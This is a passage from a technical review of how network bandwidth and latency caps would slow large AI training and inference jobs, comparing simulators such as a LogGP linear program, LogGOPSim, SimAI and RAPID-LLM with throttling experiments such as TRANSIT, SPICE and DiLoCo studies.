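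The solver does not need to list every chain in the graph, which would be impossible with billions of arrows. It returns the run time, the slope at the current value of G, and the range over which that slope holds. LogGOPSim, a fast simulator that replays the same kind of graph message by message, gives the run time for only one network setting at a time. In tests on scientific programs, Shen and colleagues found that the solver was often more than six times as fast as LogGOPSim even for a single setting.

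The linear program can also maximise G under a limit on T. Shen and colleagues used this method to find how much latency an application tolerates, and it works for bandwidth too. In the example, limiting the loss to 5% keeps T at or below 4.2 milliseconds. The largest G allowed is then 0.12, or 67 Gb/s. By solving the linear program once, a regulator could therefore find the strictest cap that slows a given job by no more than 5%, if the model is right.

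### Adapting the method to GPUs

Shen and colleagues designed the original method for scientific programs with one process per machine. On GPU clusters, it wrongly treats the very fast links inside a machine like the slower links between machines. It also lets several channels send through one network card at once, as if each had the card to itself. For a single all-reduce of 128 MiB on 64 GPUs, it underestimated the run time at zero latency by 15% and counted 15 messages between machines on the longest chain instead of four.

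Bonato and colleagues therefore hold L and G constant for links inside a machine and vary them only for the network outside. This keeps a simulated bandwidth cap from slowing traffic that never crosses the capped link. They also add constraints that make messages to the same destination leave one after another. Without these constraints, the model would let too much data through the capped link.

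The graph is so large that the linear program also had to be split up. An iteration of Llama 8B training on 16 GPUs contains 202 collective operations per GPU, but only 15 different kinds, because most layers of the model are alike. Bonato and colleagues solve a separate linear program for each kind, store the resulting curve, and combine the curves with the recorded computing times in a much smaller program. This took under two minutes, compared with 83 minutes for a single large program, and the two answers differed by 0.7%. For Grok on 4,096 GPUs, a single program would need an estimated 34 terabytes of memory. The divided version needs about 200 gigabytes and four hours, after which a sweep over hundreds of network settings takes less than a second.

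### Accuracy at the native network speed

Bonato and colleagues compared predicted and measured run times for Grok at nine sizes, from 16 to 4,096 GPUs. Over the eight sizes with complete recordings, the mean error was about 9% for the linear program and 3% for LogGOPSim. At 4,096 GPUs, both predictions were within 10% of the available measurement.

All the hardware measurements used the network's native settings, so they test only one point on each job's curve. They don't test the slope, which the loss from a bandwidth cap depends on. The linear program and LogGOPSim also agree closely at latencies far above the native one, but this only shows that the two programs apply the same LogGP model consistently.

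A model that matches a job's step time exactly at native bandwidth can still be badly wrong when bandwidth is capped. Suppose a step takes 1.0 seconds on the real machine, and two models both match that time, with no overlap between computing and data transfer. In the first, computing takes 0.9 seconds and transfer takes 0.1. In the second, they take 0.8 and 0.2. At a hundredth of the bandwidth, the first model predicts 10.9 seconds and the second predicts 20.8.

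Overlapped traffic is even harder to check. It adds nothing to the run time at native speed, so a model could count twice as many bytes as the job sends without visible error, but under a strict cap those bytes could determine the run time. Grok is a particularly weak test of this because its predicted run time hardly depends on bandwidth.

A discrepancy between two earlier papers suggests that a model may predict run times accurately even when its bandwidth value is wrong. Shen and colleagues tested the latency method on a 188-machine cluster with 56 Gb/s links, and the ATLAHS tests on scientific programs used the same cluster. A 56 Gb/s link takes about 0.14 nanoseconds to send a byte. The ATLAHS paper lists 0.18, but Shen and colleagues list 0.018, which is the time per bit. This may be a misprint, but if the model really used that value, it treated the links as about eight times faster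 than they were and still predicted run times to within about 2%.

### Llama, Grok and a small inference job

Bonato and colleagues report their main results for three jobs at bandwidths from 10 to 1,600 Gb/s. Training Llama 70B on 128 GPUs slows sharply below 200 Gb/s and gains little above 800 Gb/s. Bandwidth barely affects Grok training on 4,096 GPUs, because computing takes up most of the job's longest chain. It also barely affects Llama 8B inference on eight GPUs, because that job's longest chain carries very little data.

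Llama's slowdown looks sharp at low bandwidth partly because run time is plotted against bandwidth rather than G. Once data transfer dominates, run time rises linearly with G, but it rises more and more steeply as bandwidth falls, because each halving of bandwidth doubles the run time. Reducing bandwidth from 200 to 100 Gb/s can therefore add more time than reducing it from 800 to 200 Gb/s, even though the reduction is smaller.

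The largest of the three jobs was not the most sensitive to bandwidth, so the number of GPUs is a poor predictor of sensitivity. But the comparison does not isolate a single cause, because the jobs differ in the model, how it was divided among GPUs, and the hardware. Grok ran on a Microsoft Azure cluster with newer GPUs and 800 Gb/s links, while the other two jobs ran on the Swiss supercomputer Alps with 200 Gb/s links.

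Grok is much more sensitive to latency. When latency exceeds about 50 microseconds, its longest chain contains roughly 22,500 sequential messages between machines, so an extra millisecond on each would add about 22 seconds. In the published sweep, raising latency from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond increases the predicted iteration time from about 11 to 31 seconds. An enforcement device that delayed every message by a millisecond would therefore slow this job far more than a moderate cut in bandwidth would.

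Grok's tolerance of low bandwidth also holds only within the range of the sweep. The slope can only increase at lower bandwidths, and the restricted setting of 1 Mb/s suggested for one type of switch is 10,000 times below the lowest bandwidth tested. At that speed, sending 1.4 megabytes across a link would take 11 seconds, which is how long the whole iteration takes now. A training step for a 314-billion-parameter model has to move far more data than that between machines.

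### Which baseline gives a thirtyfold slowdown

Bonato and colleagues report a nearly thirtyfold slowdown for Llama at 20 Gb/s. This cannot be relative to their stated baseline, the native 200 Gb/s of Alps, because going from 200 to 20 Gb/s cuts bandwidth only tenfold.

They also report that going from 100 to 200 Gb/s roughly halves the iteration time, which is enough to work out the slowdown from 200 to 20 Gb/s. If the time at 200 Gb/s is 1, then at 100 Gb/s, where G is twice as large, it is about 2. The curve never becomes less steep, so each further increase in G by its original value must add at least 1. At 20 Gb/s, G is ten times its original value, so the time is at least 1 + 9 × 1 = 10. It is also at most 10, because a tenfold cut in bandwidth can't slow an iteration more than tenfold. If "roughly halves" means a factor of 1.8 instead of 2, the same reasoning gives a slowdown between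 8.2 and 10.

A thirtyfold slowdown at 20 Gb/s requires a baseline of at least 600 Gb/s. The baseline is most likely 800 Gb/s, the native speed of the Azure cluster, but the paper doesn't state this for Llama. If so, the Llama job would take about a third as long at 800 Gb/s as at 200, which fits the finding that bandwidth beyond 800 Gb/s improves performance little. A slowdown of about 10 times at 20 Gb/s relative to 200 Gb/s is safer to quote.

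The estimated slowdown depends on which network the operator would otherwise have used. A cap of 20 Gb/s makes this job take about 30 times as long as it would on an 800 Gb/s network, but only ten times as long as on a 200 Gb/s network.

### Congestion makes the real loss larger

Shen and colleagues, who developed ATLAHS, showed how much the congestion that LogGP leaves out can matter. They replayed a Llama 7B training job in both LogGOPSim and htsim, which simulates every packet. On a full network, the two predicted run times were within 1% of each other. With a 4:1 taper, LogGOPSim's prediction stayed the same because each machine's own link was as fast as before. In htsim, the overloaded upward links dropped packets, and the gap between the predictions grew to more than 120%.

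A cap at the edge of a pod has the same structure as this taper. A LogGP model that includes only the speed of each machine's link would not capture the cap. An analyst could assign a larger G to messages that cross the edge, but the model still would not account for queues and lost packets.

On the same tapered network, Llama took 36% longer when its machines were scattered at random among those of another job than when each job had a compact block. Performance also depends on how machines slow their sending when the network is congested. Two methods for doing this, Swift and MPRDMA, performed about equally in synthetic tests, but a training iteration took about 4% longer with Swift. In a simulated storage system with an 8:1 taper, the average transfer took 14% longer with a third method, NDP, than with MPRDMA, and the slowest transfer took 77% longer.

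Bonato and colleagues tried to allow for irregular delays by mixing two predictions for Grok, one with a latency of 5 microseconds and one with 250. The combined prediction is 5% slower if 10% of messages have the higher latency, and more than 24% slower if half do. This in effect assumes that all the messages in an iteration are late together. Late messages scattered among many machines can cause a larger slowdown, because a single one can delay a whole collective operation.

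### Frozen software makes the real loss smaller

The second bias works in the opposite direction, because a trace keeps the original software settings, which an operator under a cap would retune. For AI jobs, these settings include the algorithm, number of channels and slice size chosen by NCCL, and how the training software divided the model among GPUs.

In *RAPID-LLM*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2025) simulated training Llama 3.1 405B on 128 to 4,096 A100 GPUs, with either 400 or 200 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth per machine. For each GPU count and bandwidth, they tried every way of dividing the model that fitted in memory and picked the fastest. Halving the bandwidth made no visible difference up to 2,048 GPUs. At 4,096, the best division on the slower network took 1.64 times as long as the best on the faster one.

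As bandwidth fell, performance dropped first in setups that divided the work into many copies of the model with few pipeline stages. In a pipeline, each group of GPUs holds some of the model's layers and passes only intermediate results to the next group, so it sends much less data than an all-reduce over the whole model. A trace recorded with many copies and few stages would therefore predict a larger loss than necessary, because the operator could switch to fewer copies and more stages.

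Using the same simulator, Karfakis and colleagues found that the best way to divide the work among GPUs can change when just one link is slow. They simulated Llama 70B training on 96 GPUs and reduced the bandwidth of each link in turn. When a link lost 75% of its bandwidth, the division that was fastest on a healthy network was 4.9% slower than an alternative in the median case.

This experiment is another reason not to extrapolate from mild cuts. Averaged over the positions of the slow link, a 25% loss of bandwidth slowed training by at most 1.8% in any of six divisions. The simulated slowdown from a 75% loss was as high as 34.8%. Linear extrapolation from the 25% loss would give at most 16%, since a 75% loss adds nine times as much transfer time per byte.

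Bonato and colleagues describe their run times as lower bounds, but this is true only for the recorded software settings. Even with those settings, the slowdown is not a lower bound, because it is the run time at reduced bandwidth divided by the run time at native speed, and both may be too short. Congestion usually grows as links fill up, so leaving it out probably understates the slowdown. The error from keeping the software settings fixed may be larger or smaller, depending on the job, and the two errors need not cancel.

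### Other jobs on the same link

The models described so far treat one job at a time, but jobs in a shared cluster compete for bandwidth. In *Accurate Simulation of Distributed Training Jobs with Network Contention Modeling*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this competition on two servers with eight older V100 GPUs each and a 5 Gb/s link between them. They ran two training jobs at once, each using four GPUs on each server, in every combination of 12 models. Sharing increased the time per iteration by 33% on average and by 114% in the worst case. The network accounted for 89% of the average increase.

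Their simulator, MoSim, starts from a simple formula:

iteration time = computing time + S × communication time

S is 1 if the jobs' combined demand fits within the shared link's capacity. Otherwise it is the combined demand divided by the capacity. For a job that spans several servers, the most crowded network card determines S.

At a pod's edge, the formula has to include the traffic of every job that crosses it. Suppose three jobs each need 100 Gb/s across an edge with a capacity of 400 Gb/s. S is 1, so none of them slows down. If a cap reduces the capacity to 40 Gb/s, S rises to 7.5. Modeling one job alone would give S = 2.5 and put communication time at a third of its real value.

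Yoo and colleagues tested older cluster simulators against a 6.6-hour series of 30 jobs on the same servers. Tiresias, which ignores contention, had an error of 59% in average training time and 74% in average completion time. Pollux, which adds a flat 10% to the time of jobs that run together, was hardly better, at 57% and 72%. The errors in completion time are larger because a job that finishes late also delays the jobs waiting for its GPUs. In a larger test with 60 jobs on four servers, MoSim's error in average completion time was 11 to 22%, depending on how the scheduler placed the jobs, compared with 33 to 54% for Tiresias and Pollux.

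### What other AI simulators include

A simulator of AI training needs a list of operations and a model of the network. A recording provides a realistic list, but only if someone has already run the job at the right size. *SimAI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), mainly from Alibaba, avoids the need for a full-size run by running the real training software on a single machine and making it behave as if it were part of a large cluster. The software skips all communication but still produces the sequence of operations. SimAI then combines measured computing times with a packet-level model of the network that includes parts of NCCL.

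RAPID-LLM calculates the time of each operation from a description of the model and the GPU, including how data moves through the GPU's memory, so it needs no recording. In its network model, each link has a queue where data waits when the link is busy.

Karfakis and colleagues also describe ASTRA-sim, a widely used simulator with three network models. The simplest calculates transfer time from size, latency and bandwidth, and does not model congestion. The second models congestion but can represent only a single-level network whose links are all equal and healthy. The third passes the traffic to ns-3, a packet-level simulator. It is by far the slowest, but it is the only one that can represent a pod with fast internal links and a slow, congested external link.

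Packet-level simulation is slow. According to Wang and colleagues, simulating one iteration of GPT-3 training on 128 GPUs with ASTRA-sim and a recorded workload can take a day, while the real hardware needs two seconds. Long, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* that simulating GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters takes several weeks with ns-3. Simulators that calculate only the average rate of each transfer are faster, but their predicted transfer times were off by about 20% in the same paper's tests.

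Long and colleagues built Wormhole, a tool that speeds up simulation while keeping most of the detail. During AI training, transfer rates are steady for more than 97% of the time, and the same patterns of competition between transfers recur thousands of times. Wormhole skips the steady periods and reuses earlier results for repeated patterns. Doing this and running on several processor cores cut one simulation of training on 128 GPUs from nine hours to five minutes. The error was under 1%, measured against the ns-3 simulator rather than a real network.

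The table compares the tools. Errors are relative to measured performance unless otherwise noted. The times for LogGOPSim, htsim and ASTRA-sim are for the same Llama job on 32 machines.

| Tool and source | Workload | Network model | Time to simulate | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program, Bonato and colleagues | recording | LogGP, no congestion | 4 hours for 4,096 GPUs | about 9% |
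| LogGOPSim, Shen and colleagues | recording | LogGP, no congestion | 4 minutes | under 5% |
| htsim, Shen and colleagues | recording | packets | 85 minutes | under 5% |
| ASTRA-sim, Shen and colleagues | recording | simplest version | 11 minutes | larger than for the two above |
| SimAI, Wang and colleagues | training software on one machine | packets | no comparable figure | 1.9% on average |
| RAPID-LLM, Karfakis and colleagues | description of the model | a queue for each link | no comparable figure | 10.0% on average |
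| Wormhole, Long and colleagues | simulated training traffic | packets, steady periods skipped | 5 minutes for 128 GPUs | under 1% relative to ns-3 |

These percentages can't be used to rank the tools, because each team chose its own jobs. RAPID-LLM's 10.0% is an average over 124 published training and inference results, only 31 of which were used to set its constants. *Charon* (2026), a simulator from ByteDance, has a reported error below 5.35% overall and below 3.74% for training on a large cluster.

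Comparisons of simulators on the same jobs usually come from the developers of a rival tool. In the ATLAHS tests, ASTRA-sim completed only two of the AI jobs and stopped with errors on the rest. Karfakis and colleagues found that ASTRA-sim underestimated run times by 55 to 84% on four jobs when it used workloads from a generator called STAGE. They traced the discrepancy to STAGE, which ignored a setting that makes GPUs repeat some calculations to save memory. Even a good network model cannot correct errors in the workload's list of operations. *LM-SimBench* (2026) offers a more neutral test. It provides total run times and detailed timings from the same training runs, so users can check whether errors in predicted computing and communication times cancel out.

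### Tests with less bandwidth

None of the error figures for ATLAHS, RAPID-LLM or the linear program comes from a deliberately slowed network. The averages for SimAI and Charon do not isolate the effect of bandwidth either. RAPID-LLM's 124 cases include clusters with different networks, but the clusters with faster networks also have newer GPUs, so an error in the predicted computing speed could offset an opposite error in the predicted effect of bandwidth.

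*CALIPER* (Lahmer, Seibel and colleagues, 2026) explains why a simulator's good fit at one setting is weak evidence that it will be accurate at another. Some of a simulator's parameters, such as link speed, come directly from the hardware. Others have no direct counterpart in the hardware, so researchers adjust them until the predictions match measurements. Different combinations of values can match the same measurements equally well, because an error in one parameter can offset an error in another.

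Their remedy is to keep the hardware values fixed, adjust only the others, and then test the result on measurements not used in the fitting. On a GPU system at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, the mean error was below 5% in tests that varied message size, the number of GPUs and their placement.

To predict the effect of a cap, an analyst has to change the parameter that this procedure keeps fixed and assume that the adjusted parameters remain valid. That assumption can fail. Machines in the throttled Cray achieved 53% of the link's nominal bandwidth at full speed but 88% at the lowest setting, so a simulator that assumed 53% throughout would have predicted about 40% too little bandwidth at the lowest setting. RAPID-LLM similarly sets usable bandwidth at 80% of the nominal value in every case.

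MoSim was tested on pairs of jobs sharing a link, which is closer to a real test of reduced bandwidth because the second job takes bandwidth away from the first. Over 144 pairings, its predicted slowdown factors differed from the measured ones by 8.6% on average. Assuming no slowdown would have given an error of 30%, so the formula captured most of the effect. But the average slowdown factor was only 1.33, and contention also causes queues and some competition for computing resources, which a simple bandwidth cap might not.

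The delays that Shen and colleagues injected provided a proper test for latency. The nearest equivalent for bandwidth is a small experiment in *UNIFERENCE* (Eldenk and Xia, 2026), which ran a language model across four Jetson boards, small computers with built-in GPUs, and used a router to limit the speed of the links. With a latency of 1 millisecond, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 Mb/s raised the run time from 0.43 to 1.25 seconds for an input of 269 tokens (a slowdown of 2.9 times) and from 1.09 to 3.89 seconds for 1,002 tokens (3.6 times).

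Eldenk and Xia did not publish predictions for those run times. They used the throttled boards to test whether a change to the program saved as much time as it had in their simulator. The simulated gain was 1 to 10%, and the measured results ranged from a 19% loss to a 16% gain.

They did check predicted communication times separately, on networks at normal speed. The error was about 5% on a cluster with 1 Gb/s Ethernet, but 21 to 36% on one with InfiniBand and NCCL, the kind of network that large AI jobs use. Estimating the slowdown of a capped AI cluster requires accurate figures for both the slow network and the fast one it is compared with, and here the error was larger for the fast one.

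## Throttled networks in GPU training, 2026

The published error figures for AI simulators are weak evidence of how accurate they are at reduced bandwidth. In 2026 several research groups tested the effect more directly, as the Berkeley experiment had, by slowing the network of a real GPU system and timing the training. Such a test includes whatever overlap the software achieves, without having to model it. But it covers only one program on one, usually small, system, and the method used to slow the network can itself distort the result.

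### Ways to slow a network

The cleanest way to estimate the loss is to lower the speed of the network cards. Kim, Satchanov and colleagues at the University of Illinois and IBM used a configuration tool to cap 400 Gb/s cards at 100 Gb/s (*TRANSIT*, 2026). *Breaking the Duplex Barrier* (2026) describes a tighter limit of 5 Gb/s on 100 Gb/s ports for a training job on three servers.

Another method is traffic shaping, in which the operating system delays packets to keep to a set rate. Shin, Park and colleagues (*GeoMesh*, 2026) used it to make four GPUs in one data centre communicate as if they were in South Africa, Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway. They measured bandwidths of 580 to 940 Mb/s between Microsoft's cloud regions in those countries and limited the links between the GPUs to the same rates. They did not reproduce other features of long-distance links, such as variable delay.

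Latency can matter more than bandwidth. *Agora* (2026) reports on a language model trained over the internet by volunteers with at least 200 Mb/s each. Bandwidth above that minimum did not increase throughput, but volunteers with the highest latency processed about 40% less than those with the lowest, partly because their GPUs also tended to be slower.

In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) imitated a whole network inside one computer by giving each of its eight GPUs its own virtual network connection and capping all the connections at 1, 2, 5 or 10 Gb/s. GPUs in one machine normally exchange data by direct routes that would bypass these caps, so the researchers turned those routes off and sent everything through network sockets, the ordinary but slower way for programs to communicate. They left the direct routes on for the uncapped runs.

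That difference distorts the comparison between capped and uncapped runs. Ordinary data-parallel training of a model with 134 million parameters took 125 minutes without a cap and 289 minutes at 10 Gb/s. Lowering the cap from 10 to 5 Gb/s added another 25 minutes. Since that step adds at least as much transfer time per byte as imposing the 10 Gb/s cap did, the longest-chain model implies that the 10 Gb/s cap accounts for at most about 25 of the first 164 extra minutes, and most of the rest probably came from the sockets.

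In *FCDP*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly measured the performance loss from reduced bandwidth. They trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs in two machines, with three network set-ups. The first used remote direct memory access (RDMA), which bypasses the operating system, and the other two used ordinary internet protocols. The transfer times are for a test with 16 GB of data.

| Network | Training speed | Slowdown | Transfer time |
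|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s InfiniBand, RDMA | 14.1 samples/s | 1.0 | 0.95 s |
| 100 Gb/s InfiniBand, internet protocol | 4.1 samples/s | 3.4 | 3.96 s |
| 10 Gb/s Ethernet | 2.4 samples/s | 5.9 | 6.75 s |

The first two networks have the same nominal bandwidth, but the second took four times as long to move the data. An enforcement scheme that forced traffic through the operating system could cause a similar loss even with a high bandwidth cap. The table also shows that replacing 100 Gb/s InfiniBand with 10 Gb/s Ethernet cuts usable bandwidth by a factor of seven, and much of that loss comes from the change of protocol.

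Small tests also miss congestion. On machines with NVIDIA's H100 generation of GPUs, each GPU has its own network card. According to *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, this removes interference between a job's simultaneous transfers. A few such machines on an otherwise idle switch may show no congestion. Kim and colleagues cite studies of production clusters in which competition for the network affected up to 36% of training jobs.

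Timing a real training job is better than timing the network alone. *NIXT* (2026) measured one kind of transfer between machines during training on 2,048 GPUs and in isolation on the same cluster. The standard deviation of the transfer's bandwidth was 17% of the mean in training and 8% in isolation. *NIXT* attributes the extra variation to the training software, so a benchmark that only sends messages would not reproduce it.

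### TRANSIT: the same model on fewer GPUs

The slowdown from a bandwidth cap depends on how many GPUs share the job, and that number often depends on memory. Large models can need more GPUs to store the data structures used in training than to do the computation. TRANSIT is a program that reduces the number of GPUs needed by keeping some of those data structures in CPU memory.

GPU drivers can already move data between CPU and GPU memory on demand, but when GPU memory is full, they keep evicting data that the GPU soon needs again. In one test, a model that exceeded GPU memory by 15.5 GB caused 221 GB of transfers in every training step. TRANSIT lets the driver move data as usual for the first half of a step, until the most frequently used data is in GPU memory. From then on, the GPU reads the remaining data directly from CPU memory without moving it. Most of this data is the optimizer's record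 of past updates, which the GPU uses only once per step.

Kim and colleagues' main cluster had 16 machines, each with four H100 GPUs and four 400 Gb/s network cards. They tested four models and chose Llama 3 70B for the bandwidth experiment. They measured sensitivity by dividing throughput at 400 Gb/s by throughput at 100 Gb/s, which gives the slowdown from a fourfold cut in bandwidth.

With fully sharded training, the model needs 24 GPUs if everything has to fit in GPU memory. The slowdown was 1.5 on 24 GPUs and 1.3 on eight GPUs with TRANSIT. When tensor parallelism is added, so that the GPUs within a machine split individual multiplications between them, the model needs 16 GPUs. The slowdown was then 2.4 on 16 GPUs and 1.5 on eight with TRANSIT.

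The table gives throughput for the second arrangement. The figures at 400 Gb/s are the measured figures at 100 Gb/s multiplied by the slowdown.

| | 16 GPUs, no CPU memory | 8 GPUs with TRANSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Per GPU at 400 Gb/s | about 269 TFLOP/s | about 242 TFLOP/s |
| Per GPU at 100 Gb/s | 112 TFLOP/s | 161 TFLOP/s |
| Whole job at 100 Gb/s | 1,792 TFLOP/s | 1,288 TFLOP/s |

At 100 Gb/s, each GPU works 44% faster in an 8-GPU job than in a 16-GPU job. The smaller job takes 1.4 times as long but uses 30% fewer GPU-hours. A laboratory waiting for one model would use all 16 GPUs. A computing centre with a queue could run two 8-GPU jobs side by side and get 44% more work from the same hardware, if the jobs do not compete for the network.

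The size of the loss from the cap depends on whether the operator measures run time or GPU-hours. Still on 16 GPUs, the capped job takes 2.4 times as long as it does at 400 Gb/s and uses 2.4 times as many GPU-hours. Switching to eight GPUs reduces GPU-hours to 1.7 times the 400 Gb/s baseline but increases run time to 3.3 times the baseline.

### Why the smaller job tolerates the cap better

When fully sharded training splits a model evenly across n machines, each machine must collect (n − 1)/n of it from the others. Going from four machines to two reduces this fraction from three quarters to one half, a drop of a third. Kim and colleagues measured a 33% drop in each machine's network traffic.

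This drop explains most of the gain if communication overlaps almost perfectly with computing. Suppose the computing for a fixed amount of work takes 1 unit of time on 16 GPUs. A slowdown of 2.4 at 100 Gb/s then means that communication takes 2.4 units at that bandwidth and 0.6 at 400 Gb/s, where it finishes before the computing does. On eight GPUs, the same work involves a third less traffic, so communication takes 1.6 units at 100 Gb/s. Computing takes about 1.1 because CPU memory is slower. The predicted slowdown is 1.6/1.1, or about 1.45, and each GPU should work 2.4/1.6 = 1.5 times as fast at 100 Gb/s as in the larger job. The measured slowdown is 1.5, and each GPU works 1.44 times as fast. With no overlap, the same steps predict a slowdown of 1.8 and a gain of 17%.

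Using CPU memory slows each GPU by about 10% on the fast network but has no effect on speed on the slow one, where the GPUs would have spent that time waiting for the network anyway.

Using fewer GPUs helps less when the model is divided in other ways. If it is spread over individual GPUs, going from 24 to eight reduces the fraction each GPU must fetch from the others by only 9%, from 23/24 to 7/8. This fits the smaller improvement in the slowdown ratio, from 1.5 to 1.3. In a pipeline, traffic between neighbouring stages stays about the same however many machines there are. Very large cuts in the number of GPUs can also lower the throughput of each one. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, lost 25% of its throughput per GPU when it ran on a quarter of its usual 64 GPUs. In such cases, a low slowdown ratio partly reflects poor performance at full bandwidth.

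The gain also depends on recent software. On a second cluster at full network speed, TRANSIT reached 433 TFLOP/s per GPU with 16 GPUs, slightly more than the 418 TFLOP/s reached by a 24-GPU job that used no CPU memory. Three older systems for using CPU memory reached 258 to 305 TFLOP/s. With any of them, moving to fewer GPUs would have been much less attractive.

Capping the bandwidth of a few machines can slow a whole job. When Kim and colleagues lowered the network cards of one machine out of 16 to 100 Gb/s, a quarter of their normal speed, the throughput of a 64-GPU job fell by half because the other machines had to wait for the slow one. Capping all 16 would slow the job by a factor of between 2 and 4, since capping more machines cannot speed it up and a fourfold cut in bandwidth cannot slow it more than fourfold.

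The same reasoning extends the Llama results to lower bandwidths. At 10 Gb/s, a fortieth of full speed, a straight line through the two measurements gives a minimum slowdown of a factor of 19 for the 16-GPU job. The maximum is a factor of 24, ten times the slowdown at 100 Gb/s. The 24-GPU job has a wider range, from 7.5 to 15, because its milder slowdown gives less information about where its threshold lies. Both ranges assume unchanged software and no additional congestion.

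Most of these measured slowdowns are smaller than the one Bonato and colleagues predicted for a model of the same size on 128 GPUs. They predicted that going from 200 to 100 Gb/s would roughly double the iteration time, so a cut from 400 to 100 Gb/s would increase it by a factor of at least 2. The two studies used different hardware and divided the model differently, so the gap does not show that the prediction was wrong.

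### Sending less data in each exchange

Unlike TRANSIT, which runs the same training procedure on fewer machines, SPICE changes the procedure. It trains several copies of a model, called replicas, on different data. After each step, a replica sends about 3% of its parameters, those with the largest accumulated changes, to a few other replicas. It records the changes it has not sent and includes them in later messages. The recipients change from round to round, so information still reaches every replica.

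With eight replicas and four partners each, a replica sends an eighth of the model's parameter values per step. A ring all-reduce would send 1.75 times the whole model. Cagnasso and colleagues timed both methods on their virtual network, with these results in hours and minutes:

| Model and method | No cap | 10 Gb/s | 5 Gb/s | 2 Gb/s | 1 Gb/s | Slowdown, 10 to 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
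| 134M, data-parallel | 2:05 | 4:49 | 5:14 | 5:35 | 7:08 | 1.5 |
| 134M, SPICE | 1:35 | 1:46 | 1:48 | 1:50 | 1:55 | 1.1 |
| 551M, data-parallel | 23:24 | 48:40 | 51:56 | 55:16 | 69:38 | 1.4 |
| 551M, SPICE | 20:12 | 23:17 | 23:39 | 24:17 | 25:56 | 1.1 |

The last column compares only capped runs, which all used the same kind of connection. A tenfold cut in bandwidth slowed data-parallel training by 40 to 50% and SPICE by about 10%.

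For the smaller model, SPICE at 1 Gb/s was even faster than data-parallel training with no cap. But the operator could also have used SPICE on the fast network, so the effect of the cap should be measured against that. The time then rises from 1:35 to 1:55, a slowdown by a factor of 1.2, part of which comes from the change of connection.

### Training speed and model quality

Processing data faster is useful only if the model learns as much from it. Researchers usually measure this by validation loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Data-parallel training reproduces the result of a single large machine, but models trained with methods that send less data usually learn slightly less from each token. The smaller model reached a final loss of 3.19 using SPICE with eight replicas, compared with 3.17 using data-parallel training.

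Cagnasso and colleagues trained SPICE for as long as data-parallel training took at 1 Gb/s. Because SPICE was faster, it reached a 6% lower loss in that time. They ran each configuration only once, but a related method varied by at most 0.011 between runs, so a 6% gap is far too large to be chance.

Throughput alone can also be misleading, because a run that processes more tokens per second can end with a higher (worse) loss. *ResBM* (2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model over 80 Mb/s links for 12 hours with two optimizers, the rules for updating the model at each step. With AdamW, the standard choice, training processed 7,681 tokens per second and ended at a loss of 4.10. With Muon, a newer optimizer, it processed 6,795 tokens per second and ended at a loss of 4.03.

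Letting GPUs train without waiting for one another can reduce how much a model learns per token. Shin and colleagues compared training with and without this waiting. After 3 billion tokens each, the model trained without waiting had a perplexity of 25.7, and the other had 23.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this 11.7% gap is a difference of only 0.11 in loss. They therefore judge methods by the time needed to reach a given perplexity, which accounts for both speed and learning.

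DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, is the best-studied method for training with less communication. Each replica trains alone for a number of steps, often 30 or more, before the replicas combine their changes. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated how much bandwidth this saves in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. To spend half the time computing when training a 10-billion-parameter model, data-parallel training needs about 105 Gb/s, while DiLoCo needs 3 Gb/s if it combines changes every 50 steps. Both figures are calculated for an idealised network, and the paper's training times are also idealised.

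In real training runs, DiLoCo's loss with eight replicas was 3.9% higher than data-parallel training's for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two replicas, its loss was slightly lower than data-parallel training's at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters. Part of that advantage is unrelated to the network. A single replica, which saves no communication, also beat data-parallel training at every size, because DiLoCo adds a useful correction every 30 steps. Anyone with a fast network could use the single-replica version, so it is the fairer baseline. Compared with it, two replicas had 0.3% higher loss at 2.4 billion parameters and equal loss at 10 billion.

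Even a small difference in loss can take a lot of computing to remove. Charles and colleagues found that with eight replicas, loss falls in proportion to N^(−0.1018), where N is the number of parameters and the amount of training data grows with N. Closing the 1.1% gap at 2.4 billion parameters would take a model

(2.351 / 2.326)^(1/0.1018) ≈ 1.11

times as large. Because the data grow too, that requires about 1.11² = 1.23 times as much computing. The delay in reaching a given quality is then

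slowdown in progress = slowdown in throughput × extra computing for equal quality

If a cap reduces throughput by a factor of 1.1, it delays progress by a factor of 1.1 × 1.23, or about 1.35. The larger model also costs more to run afterwards.

Model quality falls further as the number of replicas grows. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 512 million parameters on a fixed amount of data. With 96 replicas and AdamW, the loss was 12% higher than with data-parallel training, and perplexity was 37% higher. With 96 replicas and SPlus, another optimizer, the loss was only 2.1% higher than with data-parallel SPlus, but 3.9% higher than the best data-parallel result, which came from a third optimizer, SOAP. *MuLoCo* likewise reports that replacing AdamW with Muon improves DiLoCo.

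More frequent communication would not necessarily fix this. When Belilovsky and colleagues averaged the replicas after every step, the loss still rose as they added replicas. Each replica trains on a smaller share of the data, so its estimate of how to change the model is noisier. Most modern optimizers rescale that estimate, and averaging the rescaled estimates gives a different result from rescaling their average.

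Quality lost to poor training settings can also be mistaken for a loss caused by the network. *DistP* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) develops rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones when replicas train separately. At 823 million parameters, these rules lowered validation loss by 8.1% compared with a baseline that also had no tuning at that size. A study that switches to training replicas separately without adjusting its settings could therefore greatly overstate the loss in quality.

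### What a test of unchanged software measures

A throttling test usually runs the same program at two interconnect speeds, so it measures the loss on the first day of a bandwidth cap. Users then start to adapt their programs, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it trained on chips with slower links. Because they can keep the old program if they find nothing better, the first day's slowdown is an upper estimate of the lasting one.

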